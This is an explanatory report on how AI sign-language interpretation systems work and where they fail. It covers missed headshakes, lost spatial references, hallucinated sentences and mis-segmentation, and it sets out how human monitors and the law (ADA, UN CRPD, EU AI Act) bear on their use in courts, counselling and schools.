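# Human monitoring of AI sign-language interpretation in courts, counselling and educational assessment

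## AI sign-language interpretation and the role of a human monitor

AI sign-language interpretation uses software, in place of a human interpreter, to translate signing into written or spoken words, or words into signing. Researchers began work on it in the 1980s and for decades dealt mostly with single signs and small vocabularies. Tran (2023) wrote in *Automatic Sign Language Translation Perspectives* that there was still no viable general system. In 2026 several companies announced systems for public and commercial use. The case for these systems is that human interpreters can be hard to get. Tran cites a shortage of interpreters, weak legal rights to have one, and difficulty scheduling them.

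A human monitor checks the software's output against what somebody signed or said, and has the power to correct or stop it. The job matters most where a deaf person could lose their liberty, treatment or schooling because of a wrong interpretation. The monitor must know both the sign language and the spoken language, which hearing people often don't realise are separate languages.

### How signing carries meaning

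Sign languages have their own vocabulary and grammar, separate from those of spoken languages, and they differ from country to country. American Sign Language (ASL) and British Sign Language (BSL) are different languages, even though English is the main spoken language in both countries. *Machine Translation for Sign Languages* (Mercanoglu Sincan, Pelykh and colleagues, 2027), a review by deaf and hearing researchers at the University of Surrey, notes that signs with a fixed dictionary form may make up less than 60% of what people sign. Much of the rest is pointing, depiction and fingerspelling, and signers also use parts of the body other than the hands to convey grammar.

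Non-manual signals are movements of the face, gaze, mouth, head and body. Suppose a man in a police interview signs "I", "take" and "money". If he shakes his head as he signs, he is denying that he took the money, and in many sign languages the headshake is enough without a hand sign for "not". If he makes the same hand signs with raised eyebrows instead, he is asking a question. Signers can also shift their posture and gaze to show that they are reporting someone else's words or point of view.

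The signing space is the area in front of the signer, where she assigns locations to people and things. A witness might place her brother on the left and her landlord on the right, then move the sign for "give" from left to right to say that her brother gave the landlord something. The opposite movement would mean that the landlord gave something to her brother. Ten minutes later she may refer to her brother only by pointing to the left, and anyone who has lost track of the locations will not know whom she means.

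Depicting signs show the shape or path of a thing. In an example from the review, a flat hand stands for a vehicle, and the hand's movement shows the vehicle driving or parking. No dictionary lists every such movement, because signers create them as needed.

Signers use fingerspelling, which has a handshape for each letter, mainly for names and technical terms. "Maria" and "Mario" differ only in the last letter of a fast sequence, and in a witness statement that letter may determine whom the witness identifies.

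### Two directions and two kinds of work

Sign-to-text systems turn a video of signing into written or spoken words. Text-to-sign systems turn words into signing by an avatar, a synthetic human figure on a screen. When a sign-to-text system makes a mistake, a hearing official reads a fluent English sentence and cannot tell that the deaf person signed something else. When an avatar signs incorrectly, the deaf person receives the wrong message, while the hearing speaker assumes that it was conveyed correctly.

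A translator works on recorded or written material and can consult a colleague and revise before anyone uses the result, whereas an interpreter works in a live exchange, where the next question depends on the last answer. Scottish school examinations offer both. *Exploring Alternative Assessments for Signing Deaf Candidates* compares an interpreter signing the exam paper face to face with a digital paper whose questions a central team has translated into BSL videos. The videos give every candidate the same wording, but a candidate who misunderstands one cannot ask the signer to clarify. In *Incorporating Avatar Signing Into Assessment Items*, McAlpine, Glauert and colleagues had hoped that an avatar would also make the wording consistent, and that it would end accidental "clues" from the interpreter.

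### How current systems work

A sign-to-text system starts with video. Some systems extract visual features, which are numerical summaries of what the pixels show. Others use body-landmark tracking, which reduces the signer to moving points on the hands, face and body and discards clothing, skin and background. A neural network then learns to connect the sequence of features or points with sentences in a spoken language.

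Older systems first converted signing into glosses, written labels such as CAR or GIVE for individual signs, and then translated these into English. This made the second step an ordinary text-translation problem, but glosses omit much of the information carried by the face, the signing space and depicting signs, which is hard to recover later. Newer systems translate the visual input directly into text, often with the help of a large language model, software trained on huge amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues credit language models with more fluent and coherent output. They also report that most leading methods still have no explicit input for facial expression, eyebrow position or head tilt, and that systems use only a short stretch of context, although a signer's pointing may refer to something from much earlier in the conversation.

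The reverse path begins with text, or with speech that a recogniser has turned into text. In the classic design, the software converts the text into glosses, finds or generates a movement for each one, joins the movements and renders them as an avatar. Early versions strung recorded fragments together and looked robotic. More recent ones learn compact units of motion from data, or generate the transitions with diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. Smoother movement makes the avatar more pleasant to watch but does not correct its grammar, and researchers have no agreed measure of whether generated signing is linguistically good.

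A system's design also affects what a monitor can inspect. A gloss-based system can display its intermediate labels, though they are incomplete. With a direct system, the monitor can only compare the signing with the finished sentence. A landmark system may send points to a server and keep no usable video, so anyone checking its work later needs a separate recording.

### The 2026 announcements

Sorenson, a large American provider of human interpreting, announced two proofs of concept on 16 April 2026. One turns written text or recorded video into ASL through a human-looking avatar. The other turns live ASL into English text for short conversations, and Sorenson (2026) named shops, restaurants, airports and hotel check-in desks as places to use it. According to Sorenson's *AI Sign Language Translation*, the deaf customer signs but receives the hearing person's reply as written English. This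 suits a bilingual signer at a hotel desk, but it suits others less well because written language can be difficult for some people whose main language is signed, as NYU Abu Dhabi's *NYUAD Student Co-Founds Startup to Make Sign Language Translation Accessible to Millions* notes.

Sorenson published no accuracy figure with the announcement and still describes the work as a pilot. In July, Sorenson's *AI Translation vs Human Interpreters* (2026) advised business customers to book a legally trained, certified ASL interpreter for any legal proceeding, and to use an ASL interpreter with AI captions for medical consultations. Sorenson has a commercial reason to defend human interpreting because it sells it, but its advice against using its own technology in courtrooms is still worth taking seriously.

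New York University Abu Dhabi presented the system from its spin-out company ChatSign as "commercially ready" and designed for government services, healthcare, education, tourism, transport and shops. The system turned spoken Arabic and English into American or Emirati Sign Language, but translation from signing to speech was still "nearing completion". The National, which interviewed the founders, nevertheless described a product that already worked both ways, including a help-desk unit with its own camera, microphone, screen and speaker. A buyer would want to see signing-to-speech translation demonstrated. As evidence of use, the university cited a campus event with more than 200 students, but it gave no accuracy figure. The founders told The National that they did not want to replace human interpreters.

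Talksign, based in Nigeria and the United Kingdom, launched two ASL models on 20 May 2026. According to company figures reported by TechCabal, Palm 1.0, the sign-to-text model, has 84.2% "semantic accuracy", meaning that the output captures the intended meaning, and 79.6% word-level accuracy. TechCabal's report names no test set or outside evaluator. If the first figure counts sentences, roughly one in six loses its meaning. A person buying coffee can correct such an error, but a defendant may never notice it. Palm tracks 133 points on the body and was trained on about 71,000 ASL samples. The second model, Echo 1.0, translates English into gloss, which is then signed by a photorealistic avatar. The company claims a delay of about 29 milliseconds, which can hardly include the time spent waiting for a speaker to finish a thought.

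Talksign's chief executive spoke of putting Palm in classrooms and hospitals. The company also conceded that medical and legal vocabulary needs further training, that the models only partly cover multi-word ASL phrases, and that Palm does not yet suit all continuous signing. (Readers who look further will find the product names reversed in Condia's *Talksign launches marketplace to solve sign language AI's data problem* (2026), which calls Palm the speech-to-sign model.)

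Google's SL2T model became available on phones in August with a narrower stated purpose, quoted in the title of Glenn (2026), *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool 'Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication'*.

### What interpreters do

A qualified interpreter can work accurately and impartially in both directions, using the vocabulary that the setting needs. Many places also define the term in law. Training takes years. Signapse, a vendor of AI signing, describes the usual American route as a two- or four-year degree in ASL interpreting, mentoring by certified interpreters and a national examination. British interpreters complete several levels of BSL qualifications, take a diploma or master's degree in interpreting, and join a professional register. They learn to interpret simultaneously, while the person is still signing or speaking, and consecutively, one segment at a time.

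A good interpreter also manages the conversation. When a depicting sign could describe two different collisions, the interpreter stops and asks the signer which one they mean. When two people talk at once, the interpreter asks one of them to wait. These interruptions greatly improve accuracy, but a system that always produces a sentence has no equivalent.

Some people's signing is unusual, limited or hard to follow, and they need a deaf interpreter working with a hearing one. They may come from another country, be young children, or have experienced language deprivation, a lack of full access to any language in early childhood that can leave lasting gaps. The deaf interpreter works out what the person means, using gesture, drawing or repeated questions where necessary, and conveys it in standard signing, which the hearing interpreter puts into speech. The two interpreters relay replies in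 the reverse order. Software that has learned mostly from fluent signing is poorly suited to this work, and a monitor with only ordinary fluency may be unable to tell how badly it is performing.

### Four degrees of human involvement

"Human oversight" can describe very different arrangements. They differ in when a person sees the output, which determines whether that person can prevent harm or only discover it.

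In the first arrangement, a human interprets alone. Software may caption the hearing speakers, but no one depends on it for the signing. A court or clinic has to judge the alternatives against this standard.

In the second, a human approves each output before it reaches anyone. Translation offices already work this way with written languages, and Thomson Reuters describes courts that use AI to help translate documents and then give the results to human reviewers. Sorenson offers optional human quality review of its avatar videos ("if desired"). The method makes sense for recorded material because the reviewer can replay the video and fix it. It is awkward in a live conversation because everybody has to wait while the approver follows the signing, reads the machine's sentence, compares the two and releases the result. Anyone who can do that at conversational speed could interpret the conversation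 themselves, so the method does little to reduce the need for scarce interpreters.

In the third arrangement, live monitoring, a human watches the AI's output as it goes out and breaks in when it is wrong. This keeps the conversation moving, but the listener has always read or heard an error before the monitor can correct it. Once the monitor notices the error, somebody must therefore halt the exchange, withdraw the wrong sentence and make sure that nobody acts on it. In court, this requires a monitor with the authority to interrupt the judge. Handing some conversations over to humans is not live monitoring. The customer-service chatbot that 360 Direct Access (2026) launched in January handles routine enquiries and passes complex ones to human agents, but the company mentions no signer watching the conversations that stay with the AI.

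In the fourth arrangement, a human reviews the AI's interpretation afterwards, before the result takes effect. This requires synchronised recordings of the signing, the hearing side and the AI's output, and it suits cases in which the decision can wait. Education Scotland's *Sitting examinations in BSL* (2024), for instance, describes exams in which a human interpreter signs the questions and the pupil's signed answers are filmed. A second person could check any translation of those answers before a mark becomes final. Review is much less useful when an error changes the course of the conversation. A detective who misunderstands one answer will base the next questions on it, and correcting the transcript a week later does not show how the interview would have gone without the error.

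All three arrangements that involve AI need a person who can compare the signing with the words. A clerk who reads only the English can tell whether it makes sense, but not whether it matches what was signed.

### Use so far in courts, counselling and education

No public record of a court using or trialling AI sign-language interpretation had been found as of October 2026. Recent court documents concern human interpreters. Illinois Judicial Branch's *Bench Card* (2026) reminds judges that state law requires courts to provide a qualified sign-language interpreter for deaf parties, witnesses, victims and jurors. California has a serious shortage of certified ASL court interpreters, which the Judicial Council of California (2026) attributes to the end of a specialist legal certificate. The Council proposes a pilot with generalist human ASL interpreters, who have less legal specialisation.

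It is less clear whether AI sign-language interpretation is used in counselling. Sorenson, ChatSign, Talksign and Google did not mention counselling when they announced their systems, although ChatSign named healthcare and Talksign named hospitals, either of which could include therapy. A private practice could also try an app without publishing anything about it.

A trial in education applies AI to a test of early Kenyan Sign Language, which teachers have used since 2023 with 835 deaf learners in ten public schools. In one part of the test, the assessor signs and the child picks a picture. In the other, the child signs words, sentences and stories in response to flashcards, and an assessor fluent in the language has to score them. *Evaluating the ability of AI to improve Kenyan Sign Language language acquisition*, a proposal for a conference session, reports that the project team began testing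 in June 2025 whether AI could transcribe those signed answers. eKitabu, which helps fund the project, describes a tool that uses AI to interpret children's responses and give rapid feedback. Neither account gives an accuracy figure for the transcription or states whether a fluent signer checks it before it affects a child's score.

The same proposal mentions that deaf teachers fluent in sign language are rare even in Kenya's schools for deaf children. This shortage makes the software attractive there, but it also means that few people could monitor it.

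## Errors a monitor has to catch

Someone fluent enough to monitor an AI interpreter also needs to know how it goes wrong. It may misread the signer's hands or face, or lose track of where she placed a person in the signing space. Its language model may add words that nobody signed. In a live conversation, the software can also misjudge where a sentence ends. An avatar can make the right hand movements but leave out the grammar that connects them.

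A hearing reader will notice some of these errors because the English is nonsense, but the more dangerous ones leave a sensible sentence.

| Error | Usual cause | What the hearing person sees | How a monitor can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed headshake | Software gives too little weight to the head and face | A sensible statement with the opposite meaning | Watch the head as well as the hands |
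| Lost referent | Software forgets who is where in the signing space | A sensible sentence about the wrong person | Follow the locations from the start |
| Misread fingerspelling | Fast letters and similar handshapes | A plausible name, or occasionally an absurd word | Ask the signer to spell it again |
| Unknown regional sign | Training data lack that variety | A different but plausible word | Know the local signs, or ask |
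| Hallucinated sentence | Language model fills a gap with likely text | Fluent text | Look for the signing behind each sentence |
| Dropped opening | Software starts translating too late | A sentence with a missing or wrong subject | Watch the first moments of each answer |
| Avatar without grammar | Software generates the hands but not the face or the use of space | Their own words, correctly transcribed | Watch the avatar |

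No court is known to have used AI sign-language interpretation, so nobody can say how often each error would occur there. The evidence comes from benchmarks, laboratory tests and examples that companies chose to publish.

### Headshakes and altered movements

In a hypothetical police interview, a detective asks a deaf man whether he knew that the flat was empty. He signs "know" while shaking his head, meaning that he didn't, but the system misses the headshake and prints "I knew." When the detective asks how he knew, he looks puzzled and asks her to repeat the question. She notes that he hesitated, which adds a second piece of false evidence.

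How a signer moves can also change the meaning. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues give the example of signing a verb slowly to mean "slowly", where English would add a word. If software recognises the verb but ignores its pace, a witness who signed that a car turned slowly into the road will appear to have said only that it turned.

Some newer systems also analyse the face. Yuan (2026), in *Here's how to use sign-to-text translation on Pixel 11*, says that Google's phone feature analyses facial expressions and body movements as well as hand shapes. Accurate translation requires this information, but software can track the position of a signer's head many times a second and still fail to translate a headshake as "not".

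### Lost locations

In another invented exchange, a woman tells a court that her sister was arguing with a boyfriend. She places the sister on her right and the boyfriend on her left. Several minutes later, a lawyer asks who struck first. She points to the left, then moves the sign for "hit" from left to right, meaning that the boyfriend hit her sister. The system no longer has the two locations stored, so it prints "She hit him first."

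English makes this worse because its sentences usually need "he" or "she". Pointing in ASL is the same for a man and a woman, so the software has to choose a pronoun. A guessed pronoun looks the same as a well-founded one. The monitor can only tell them apart by remembering where in the signing space the witness placed each person, so a monitor who joins halfway through has the same problem as the software.

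### Misspelled names and unfamiliar signs

In a hypothetical counselling session, the counsellor asks a client which tablets she takes. The client fingerspells "Lamictal", which doctors prescribe for bipolar disorder and epilepsy. The screen shows "Lamisil", a treatment for fungal infections. Both are real drugs, so the counsellor doesn't suspect an error and writes down the wrong one.

Software can often guess a missed letter in an ordinary fingerspelled word from the rest of the sentence, but the sentence helps much less with names, drugs and addresses. *FSboard* (2024) presents a collection of more than 3 million fingerspelled characters that people recorded on smartphones, including web addresses, street addresses and everyday phrases. The paper calls the output of its first test model promising but leaves trials in realistic settings to later work. Meanwhile, whenever a name matters,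 a monitor can ask the signer to spell it again or write it down.

Regional signs cause similar errors. Number signs, for example, differ between parts of Britain. Suppose a teacher asks in an arithmetic test what three plus three makes, and a pupil answers with her family's sign for "six". The system has learned a different sign for six and prints "nine". The teacher marks the answer wrong, and the pupil loses marks because of her regional sign even though her arithmetic was correct.

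In a discussion published by Gallaudet University, a university for deaf students in Washington, Miako Villanueva asks whether the data behind such systems adequately represent variety in ASL, the diversity of deaf communities and natural everyday signing. There is reason to doubt that they do, because much of the large-scale data consists of interpreters on television, according to Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues. Interpreters' signing can follow the spoken language more closely than a deaf person's signing does. Older signers, children and people from minority communities may sign quite differently from a television interpreter, and dysfluent signing differs even more.

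### Sentences that nobody signed

A hallucination is fluent output that the signed video does not support. In a hypothetical counselling session, the counsellor asks a client whether she still thinks about hurting herself. The client raises her hands, lets them drop and looks away, but the software displays "No, I'm fine now." This output replaces her silence, the most important part of the exchange, with a reassurance she did not give.

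The language model will produce a likely sentence even when the video gives it little to translate. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReSCUE*, a system for live translation, note that models trained only on video neatly cut into single sentences tend to hallucinate when they receive half a sentence or a pause. Pauses in signing are harder to detect than silence in speech, because people also move their arms when they aren't signing. Google says it worked on preventing hallucinations when nobody is signing, but it published no figure for how often they still occur.

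General-purpose AI models are a particular risk because anyone can upload a video to one. *Attention-Steered Vision-Language Models for Sign Language Translation* (2026) tested two of them on How2Sign, a collection of ASL instructional videos. It used BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human translation. GPT-5 scored 0.10 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.41, while Uni-Sign, a specialised system, scored 14.90. Both general models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but at those scores a clinic worker who uploads a patient's signed message would get English almost unrelated to it. Researchers have begun to build software that flags such sentences, but for now the reliable check is for a person to ask what signing each sentence came from.

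### Why fluent English hides errors

An older system that printed glosses might have produced "CAR HIT ME NOT", and a police officer reading that would at least suspect a problem. A modern language model turns the same uncertain material into "The car hit me", because it learned to write well-formed sentences. A reader can therefore no longer spot the remaining errors from the wording.

In *SLU-2K*, Testa, Baraldi and colleagues (2026) measured how much meaning gets lost this way. They used a language model to generate multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and four wrong ones, from correct translations of signed sentences. They discarded any question that a model could answer without seeing the sentence, and twenty people then checked more than a fifth of the remaining 2,350. To test a translation system, the team had a language model answer the questions using only the system's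 output.

The better of two specialised systems preserved the right answer to 75.2% of questions about German weather forecasts, but only 56.7% for everyday Chinese Sign Language. The other system scored 68.5% on the forecasts, although the two had similar scores on the usual measures of translation quality. In the forecasts, errors were most common with numbers. In court, a fluent translation with the wrong time can destroy an alibi. These results may understate the problem, because the questions cover actions, people, objects, places, times, numbers and weather but have no category for negation. A system could therefore score well and still miss headshakes that signal negation.

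People also prefer smooth output. Ren and colleagues compared ReSCUE with Uni-Sign in a small study with four signers, two of them deaf, and eight hearing volunteers. In short conversations, participants rated ReSCUE 4.3 out of 5 for quality and 4.4 for fluency, against 3.5 and 3.2 for Uni-Sign. In a separate task, the hearing volunteers read translations of longer descriptions and chose an answer to a question as soon as they could. They chose correctly 78.6% of the time with ReSCUE and 83.9% with Uni-Sign, though the researchers had given Uni-Sign the start and end points of each sentence. The volunteers answered about two seconds sooner with ReSCUE, so haste may explain some of the difference. Still, a hearing official's favourable impression of a system is poor evidence that it is working well.

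### When an avatar leaves out the grammar

In a hypothetical court hearing, the judge tells a deaf defendant, "You do not have to answer." The AI interpreter's avatar signs "you", "must" and "answer", but omits the headshake that marks the negation. The defendant sees "You must answer", nods and begins to explain himself. The record shows the judge's warning in English followed by the defendant's nod, so it does not reveal the interpreting error.

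No one who relies on English can find this error. The defendant may notice that the signing looks odd, but he can't compare it with what the judge said. The monitor therefore has to listen to the judge while watching the avatar, and she needs to see the avatar's face as the defendant sees it.

A monitor has to catch more than single omissions. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues warn that AI systems drift towards forms influenced by the spoken language, or produce signing that doesn't consistently belong to any particular sign language. A hearing buyer may find an avatar that signs this way convincing because it looks like what non-signers imagine signing to be. A deaf defendant who reads English well may be able to work out the original English sentence, but one who doesn't will have to guess and may nod to be polite.

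### What Google has published about SL2T

Google's sign-language-to-text model, SL2T, turns ASL into written English on the Pixel 11 phone. Google DeepMind's *Putting sign language AI into users’ hands* (12 August 2026) says the company trained it on more than 100,000 hours of data from over 50 sign languages, about a quarter of it in ASL. By comparison, YouTube-ASL, a public collection used in *Attention-Steered Vision-Language Models for Sign Language Translation*, has 984 hours. In Google's own experiments, training on many sign languages together worked better than training on one.

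SL2T works from body landmarks and uses no glosses. Google discards the video immediately to protect the signer's privacy, so any later review needs a separate recording.

SL2T scored 70 on FLEURS-ASL, a benchmark for translating ASL into English. The score is from BLEURT, which uses a trained model to estimate how close a translation is to the reference text. Google DeepMind calls this significantly higher than any previously reported score. *Lost in Translation, Found in Embeddings* (2025) lists 38.3 for an earlier model on a different part of the same benchmark, so the improvement looks large even though the two numbers aren't directly comparable. A BLEURT score of 70 does not mean that 70% of sentences are correct, and Google does not report the percentage that are. It also reports no separate results for negation or for who did what to whom.

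The company published five sample sentences, which are more useful to a monitor than the score. Three are close paraphrases of the original English. In another, SL2T changed "kicked off" to "start" in a sentence about games at ten o'clock, and put the rest of the account in the present tense. The original English of the last sample describes a feathered, warm-blooded bird of prey with claws. SL2T misread the fingerspelled "prey" and left out the claws, producing "This creature is warm-blooded, eats grey, and is covered in feathers".

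Anyone can spot an error like "eats grey". If SL2T had written "eats grain", a hearing reader would have had no reason to question it. Nobody reading only the output could have noticed the missing claws. Google attributes the remaining errors to rare signs, rapid fingerspelling, passive constructions, depicting signs, and tense when the context doesn't make it clear. In a witness statement, these errors could misstate who did something, what a weapon looked like or whether an event had already happened.

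Google also says it worked on delay, fairness for left-handed signers (about 10% of all signers), and signing with one hand while the other holds the phone, but it published no results for these. Digital Trends' *Pixel 11 introduces a new way for deaf users to communicate* points out that there are also no data for poor lighting, less controlled settings or fast, casual conversation, all of which could easily occur together in a police station at night.

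Google promotes four uses: searching the web, drafting messages and documents, giving instructions to its Gemini assistant, and replying in face-to-face conversations through the Live Transcribe app. A signer who reads English well can check a drafted message and correct it before sending it. In a conversation, the other person may respond to a sentence before the signer can correct it.

Google set up an AI Sign Language Advisory Committee of deaf organisations and other experts, and wrote an impact report with it on the model's capabilities and limitations. Google's launch article mentions the report but doesn't list any settings in which people should not use SL2T. Glenn quotes the phrase "strictly for low-stakes communication", which on any ordinary reading rules out police interviews, court hearings, therapy and graded assessments. But neither the launch article nor Yuan's instructions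 describe anything in the software that would stop an officer from opening Live Transcribe in an interview room, so the people in the room have to enforce the limit.

### How ReSCUE translates continuous signing

Many research systems receive videos that someone has already cut into sentences. Software that translates live has to find the boundaries itself, and signers don't reliably pause between sentences. In How2Sign-Long, a set of longer ASL videos that Ren and colleagues assembled, 55.9% of neighbouring sentences are fewer than ten frames (about a third of a second) apart. ReSCUE shows how software can find the boundaries live and what the drawbacks are.

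1. The video arrives in chunks of 15 frames, or about half a second. ReSCUE reduces each chunk to points on the face, hands and upper body and adds it to a buffer, a temporary store of the signing that it is working on.
2. After every chunk, the model translates the whole buffer again from the beginning. It can therefore change an early word when later signing shows that the word was wrong.
3. Constant rewriting would make the text flicker, so the model favours its previous wording. It multiplies the probability of every candidate word by 0.8, then adds 0.2 to the word that it last showed in that position. As soon as the new version departs from the old one, this advantage ends.
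4. ReSCUE hides the last part of the unfinished translation, which has the least video behind it. In the tests it hid one token, a word or piece of a word, for ASL and three for Chinese Sign Language.
5. When a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark appears in the visible text, ReSCUE commits the sentence. It fixes the wording, removes the matching video from the buffer and starts on the next sentence.

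The fourth step can prevent mistakes in the fifth. In one gardening video, the model put a full stop after "where I walk", but the full stop stayed hidden because it was the last token. Two seconds later, after processing more signing, the model continued the sentence.

The researchers trained ReSCUE on incomplete sentences, pauses and pairs of neighbouring sentences to prepare it for live use. On the Chinese videos, leaving out the pairs cut its BLEU score from 23.64 to 9.85. Removing sentence commitment cut the score to 7.91, because the buffer kept growing and the model treated the whole video as one sentence.

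The 297 videos in the How2Sign-Long test average 54 seconds each. Uni-Sign scored 0.51 BLEU on whole videos and 15.59 when the researchers supplied the true sentence boundaries. ReSCUE, which had to find the boundaries itself, scored 14.71 with an average lag of about 1.6 seconds. The pattern was the same on 12 long stories in Chinese Sign Language, where Uni-Sign scored 2.10 without the boundaries and 24.80 with them, and ReSCUE scored 23.64.

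Having to find the boundaries therefore lowered the score only slightly on this measure. But the translations contain errors even in the examples that Ren and colleagues present as successful. In one, a lesson on painting nails, the teacher describes a line at about 110 degrees, which ReSCUE translates as "ten degrees". She also says not to go all the way to the top of the nail, but the translation says that "you can go up and high". The overall score therefore gives a monitor little assurance that numbers and instructions are translated correctly.

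The reported lag can also mislead. On the Chinese stories, the standard measure gives 1.6 seconds, but a measure that allows for surplus words gives 2.7. One version of ReSCUE, trained without pauses, even had a negative average lag, as if it translated signs before the signer made them. Ren and colleagues explain that hallucinated text and sentences that end too early can make a system look faster than it is. A buyer who chooses the system with the shortest lag may therefore get one that invents more text.

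### When the software ends a sentence in the wrong place

Premature commitment is the most serious failure, because ReSCUE can't undo it. In a hypothetical police interview, a detective asks what happened at the roadside, and a man signs that he pushed his friend out of the way of a car. Partway through his answer, the system commits the sentence "I pushed him" and discards the video it came from. It then starts translating from the middle of the man's sentence and produces "The car was on the road." Both sentences are fluent, and the detective has already started asking the man why he pushed his friend.

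In a drumming video from the tests, the model similarly misread the start of a name beginning with "O" as "OK", a word that a full stop often follows. It committed "It's a kick ok." after about one second of video. The misreading ended the sentence and helped to produce a hallucination in the next text to appear, a greeting from someone called Sean. The correct translation contains no greeting at that point.

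A dropped opening occurs when the software mistakes the start of signing for a pause and discards it. Suppose a counsellor asks about medication and the client signs, "My mother thinks I should stop taking the tablets." If the software drops the opening, the counsellor reads, "I should stop taking the tablets." The text now attributes the mother's opinion to the client, and the counsellor can't tell from it that anything is missing.

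In the tests, 7.67% of the moments that ReSCUE marked as silence led to a wrong commitment. In one exercise video, "When I lock underneath my legs" became "You can see it is a little bit underneath". The model had thrown away the frames that showed who was acting, and later signing could not restore them. Its sentence count was off by an average of 3.5 per ASL video, in videos that averaged 14 sentences, and by 21 in the worst case.

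Ending a sentence too late can have the less obvious effect of erasing a correct translation. In a boxing lesson, ReSCUE first produced a translation that included "basic position", which was roughly right. But it failed to end the sentence, kept translating a growing buffer and overwrote those words, so they are missing from the final text. A hearing person could read a correct answer, respond to it and later find it missing from the transcript. Someone could also act on a mistake that the software then corrects without flagging the change.

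Removing the video after each sentence also removes any locations the signer assigned to people in that sentence. When she later points to one of those locations, ReSCUE has no record of whom she means.

Ren and colleagues recommend telling users that the output "may be revised or incorrect". In an interview or hearing, somebody also needs to save each version shown on screen and the time it appeared. Otherwise, a reviewer who reads only the final transcript can't know what a detective saw on screen when she asked a question.

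## Deciding whether AI may be used

Most of these errors would delay a hotel guest by a minute or two, but a single missed headshake in a plea hearing could put someone in prison. A court, clinic or school therefore has to decide about each kind of conversation separately, before it buys software or appoints a monitor. It can decide most cases by asking the following five questions in order.

1. What happens if the message is wrong? Consider the worst error that the software could plausibly make, such as a missing "not" or a changed date. If it could cost the person their liberty, treatment or schooling, and nobody could catch it first, a qualified interpreter should do the work. The software can then do no more than help until the interpreter arrives.
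2. Can somebody notice the error and reverse it before it does harm? That takes a person who can compare the signing with the words, and enough time to put things right.
3. Has anyone tested the system on signers like this one? Good results with television interpreters say little about an older man who uses regional signs. If nobody knows, the answer is no.
4. Can a qualified interpreter come in time? "In time" means before somebody has to make the decision, which may be weeks after the first appointment.
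5. Can the deaf person refuse the software without losing the service?

A lack of interpreters is often why someone suggests software, but it doesn't make the software more accurate, so the fourth question shouldn't come first. The deaf person's agreement comes last because nobody can sensibly agree to a risk that the institution hasn't examined.

### Directions, a hearing date and a guilty plea

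Suppose a deaf visitor asks a signing avatar on a courthouse lobby screen where courtroom 4 is, and it sends her to the wrong floor. She notices the mistake when she sees the number on the door, and asks again. The court knows in advance nearly everything the avatar will need to sign, so a deaf translator can check every clip before the screen goes into use. The British Deaf Association (2025), which has many worries about AI signing, notes that it "appears to work effectively" in similarly narrow uses such as train station displays. A visitor who dislikes the avatar can read the map or write a note to a guard.

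AI is acceptable when a court visitor is only asking for directions, and nobody needs to monitor it live. An usher should still look for latecomers before a judge treats anyone as absent. If the visitor adds that she is afraid of the man waiting outside courtroom 4, staff should call an interpreter.

A notice of a hearing date looks just as routine, but someone who comes on the wrong day can lose the case or face arrest. AI is usable here because there is time to check the signed video before the hearing. A qualified translator can compare it with the official letter before the court sends either, and the court can show the date, time and address as text beside the video. Anyone who doesn't understand the avatar should be able to get the same notice from a human signer.

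The recipient's reply needs more care. If she signs that she will be in hospital that week and the software translates this as "I will be there that week," the court would treat her absence as a broken promise. Somebody who knows the sign language should watch her video before the court acts on the translation.

Using AI to interpret a guilty plea fails on the first question. Suppose a judge asks a deaf defendant whether he understands that he is giving up his right to a trial. The AI avatar signs this badly, he nods, and the court convicts him. The judge cannot see the error. The defendant may find out only when his lawyer visits with an interpreter, and a guilty plea is hard to undo. No court is known to have tested such a system on defendants. The hearing can usually wait for an interpreter, and a defendant in custody is in a poor position to refuse what the court offers.

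A human monitor would not solve this, since anyone quick enough to check the AI's interpretation during the hearing could interpret the hearing instead. The defendant may also need to ask what the judge meant. One deaf participant in the British Deaf Association's discussions asked, "If you ask the AI interpreter questions, can they reply?"

### What disability law requires

In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) neither approves nor bans particular technologies. Its regulations require state and local bodies, including state courts and public schools, to communicate with deaf people as effectively as with everyone else. The help required depends on how the person communicates and on the length, complexity and context of the conversation. A written note may be enough to pay a parking fine but useless in a custody dispute. The help must also be timely and protect the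 person's privacy and independence.

The regulations define a qualified interpreter as someone who, on site or by video, can interpret "effectively, accurately, and impartially, both receptively and expressively", using any necessary specialised vocabulary. The definition doesn't contain the word "human", but software that reads signing and answers only in written English can't meet the "expressively" requirement. A vendor could call its software a different kind of aid, because the regulations leave the list of aids open. The court or school would then need to show that the software allows effective communication with the particular person involved.

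State and local bodies must also give "primary consideration" to the aid that the deaf person asks for. They have to provide it unless another means would be equally effective, or unless the request would fundamentally alter the service or impose an undue burden. If a deaf tenant asks for an ASL interpreter at an eviction hearing, the court can't refuse just because it already pays for an AI interpreting app. The regulations encourage private businesses, including clinics, to consult the deaf person but let the business choose the aid, as long as the communication is effective.

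Signapse's *The Right Interpreter for the Right Room* (2026) tells organisations that a tiered plan combining interpreters and AI "demonstrates proactive and proportionate compliance" with the ADA. This claim is too strong. A good plan may help an organisation meet its duty, but a deaf patient who didn't understand her diagnosis still has a complaint.

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities calls on governments to provide professional sign-language interpreters so that deaf people can use public buildings and services, to accept sign languages in official dealings, and to ensure effective access to justice. It also protects deaf people's communication in forms "of their choice". Because it calls on governments to promote access to new technology, it doesn't rule out AI, but it gives them no reason to offer software as the only choice. The European Union and the United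 Kingdom have joined the convention, while the United States has signed but not ratified it.

### Whether the EU AI Act requires a monitor

Under the EU AI Act, the maker of a system classed as "high-risk" must design it so that people can oversee it while it runs. Those people must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, override it and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. For sign-to-text, someone who doesn't know the sign language could hardly qualify. But these duties apply only to high-risk systems, and court interpreting systems may not be classed as high-risk.

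The Act's justice category covers AI that helps a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) put speech-to-text transcription of hearings outside this category, because transcription doesn't evaluate anything. The Commission accepts that mistakes in a transcript can affect fundamental rights, but doesn't consider this enough to make the system high-risk.

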